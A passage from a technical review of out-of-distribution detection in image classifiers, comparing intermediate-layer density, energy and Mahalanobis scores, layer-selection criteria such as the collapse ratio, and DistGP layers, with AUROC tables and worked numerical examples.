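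The AUROC of 0.042 in the last row is far below chance (0.5), because the first layer scores almost every house-number digit as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 test images. Postels and colleagues connect this to a known problem with generative models, which can give outliers a high density. This can happen when the outliers vary less than the training images. Suppose a layer has 100 independent features with a standard deviation of 1 on the training images, while smoother outliers have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical squared distance from the mean is 100 for the training images and 25 for the outliers, so a density model gives the outliers a higher density. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC in the last row from 0.042 to 0.958, but it would lower the one on STL-10 from 0.790 to 0.210.

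Postels and colleagues argue that deeper layers should flag fewer inputs because a deterministic layer can't add information, so H(x) ≥ H(z₀) ≥ H(z₁) and so on, where zᵢ is the output of layer i. The inequality holds for discrete variables, but the method fits continuous densities, whose entropy increases if a layer merely doubles its outputs. The entropies are also averages over familiar data, so they don't determine how any particular outlier ranks. The experiments support the conclusion better than the derivation does. As they added noise to SVHN images, the densities fitted to shallow layers flagged the images sooner, while those fitted to deeper layers behaved more like Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles.

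Early flagging isn't always desirable, since the classifier may still label a slightly noisy image correctly. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) also find that early layers are well suited to detecting image corruptions, while the best layers for detecting new classes tend to come later. They scored each layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by its energy, −ln Σᵢ exp aᵢ, where the aᵢ are the layer's activations.

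| Method | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Energy of the best hidden layer, chosen with the outliers | 0.903 | 0.960 |
| Nearest neighbours on the energies of all layers | 0.851 | 0.890 |
| Layer-wise Mahalanobis | 0.604 | 0.739 |

The second row overstates what a user could achieve, because some layers gave OOD images lower energy than familiar ones and Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked. Combining all the layers without knowing the direction did worse than using the logits alone, and they conclude that how to choose a layer remains unsolved. The results in the Mahalanobis row come from a public benchmark and are far below those of Lee and colleagues, although the networks and outlier sets also differ.

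### Choosing a layer without outliers

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, choose the layer from familiar data alone. They look for the point just before neural collapse, the contraction of each class's training features towards their mean. At every layer they compute two numbers:

collapse ratio = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

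centroid accuracy = share of validation images whose nearest class mean is the correct one

Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their class means, Σ_T is their covariance around the overall mean, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_T) is therefore the share of the variance that lies within classes. Among the layers with a ratio above 0.2, the method uses the one with the highest centroid accuracy. If the ratio is very close to 0.2, it combines the layers on either side of the collapse.

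Activations at intermediate layers can be too large to model directly. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, one such layer had 131,072 values. Its full covariance matrix would take about 137 gigabytes in double precision, and it would not be invertible because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, fewer than the number of values. Lee and colleagues avoid this by averaging each channel over space, which can hide a small abnormality. If one position in an 8 × 8 map is five standard deviations too high and the positions vary independently, the average moves by at most 0.6 of its own standard deviation. Jimenez and Katzfuss estimate a covariance for each channel, ignore correlations between channels, and shrink the channels and positions separately with a Tucker decomposition, a form of principal component analysis for arrays. They then fit one Gaussian per class to detect OOD inputs and a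 Bayesian linear classifier to predict labels.

They tested the method on Dirty-MNIST, a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits, with FashionMNIST as the OOD data. The next table shows the AUROC for detecting FashionMNIST images with the feature density and for separating ambiguous from clear digits with the predictive entropy.

| Network | Digits against clothes | Clear against ambiguous digits |
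|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, intermediate layer | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, intermediate layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The ResNet rows can't show a gain in OOD detection because the ordinary network already scores 0.99. The VGG result is more informative. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so spectral normalisation can't give it a lower bound on feature distances, yet an earlier layer separates the clothes almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, moving a Wide ResNet's predictions to the intermediate layer lowered accuracy only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.8%, and cut the expected calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005.

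The collapse ratio is only a rough guide to feature collapse, however, because it measures how training inputs vary, not where the layer maps outliers. It can err in both directions in the earlier two-coordinate example, with classes centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1.2 within each class, a layer that keeps only this coordinate has a ratio of 0.26 and a centroid accuracy of 95%, so it passes, although it maps the outlier (2, 10) to the centre of class B. If both coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, a layer that keeps both has a ratio of 0.11 and fails, although it discards no information.

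For large pretrained models, the last layer may be a better default. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, tested seven kinds of vision model and found that a single intermediate layer rarely beat the last one by much. Averaging confidence scores over a few layers helped, mainly in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They chose the combination of layers whose scores on unlabelled familiar images gave the histogram with the lowest entropy. With one version of CLIP and ImageNet as the familiar data, this cut the average false positive rate across four OOD sets from 42.3% to 30.7%, but raised the rate on one of those sets from 37.4% to 45.6%.

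A criterion that favors low entropy can also favor a useless layer. If a layer gives every image the same score, averaging that score with the last layer's score halves the spread, which usually lowers the entropy of a histogram with fixed bins. The averaging does not change the ranking of the images, so the AUROC stays the same.

Another option is to retrain the network so that its deep layers keep more information. Postels and colleagues added a training loss that requires a second network to reconstruct the image from a chosen layer, and detection improved without a noticeable loss of accuracy at low settings. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as independent of any distance metric. That is doubtful for this loss, because squared error between pixels relies on pixel distance.

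### Separate readings and carried uncertainty

Reading each layer separately can catch outliers that DistGP layers miss, because later layers can't weaken the evidence before it is read. Suppose a DistGP layer has two channels. Familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both, and an outlier has 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. If the next filter gives the channels weights of 1 and 0.1, it multiplies the second channel's variance by 0.01. The outlier then reaches the next layer with a standard deviation of 0.14, against 0.10 for a familiar input. With a lengthscale of 1 and an inducing distribution that matches the familiar input, the outlier's non-parametric variance is 0.003. A detector that reads the second channel directly measures the full difference, whatever weight the next layer gives that channel.

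The same filtering can help when the unusual channel is irrelevant, such as one that responds to overall brightness. A separate distance reading flags any unfamiliar brightness, whereas a DistGP network may learn to give that channel little weight.

DistGP layers can also respond to an unusual pattern of uncertainty. Suppose familiar inputs have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 in two units, and an outlier has 0.1 and 0.5. A detector that adds the two standard deviations gets 0.6 for both. If the means are the same, a DistGP with lengthscales of 1 and an inducing distribution at the familiar values gives the outlier a non-parametric variance of 0.47. The last layer provides a single score, so there is no need to choose a layer or fit weights across layers.

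These examples are original calculations, and they don't settle which effect matters more on real data.
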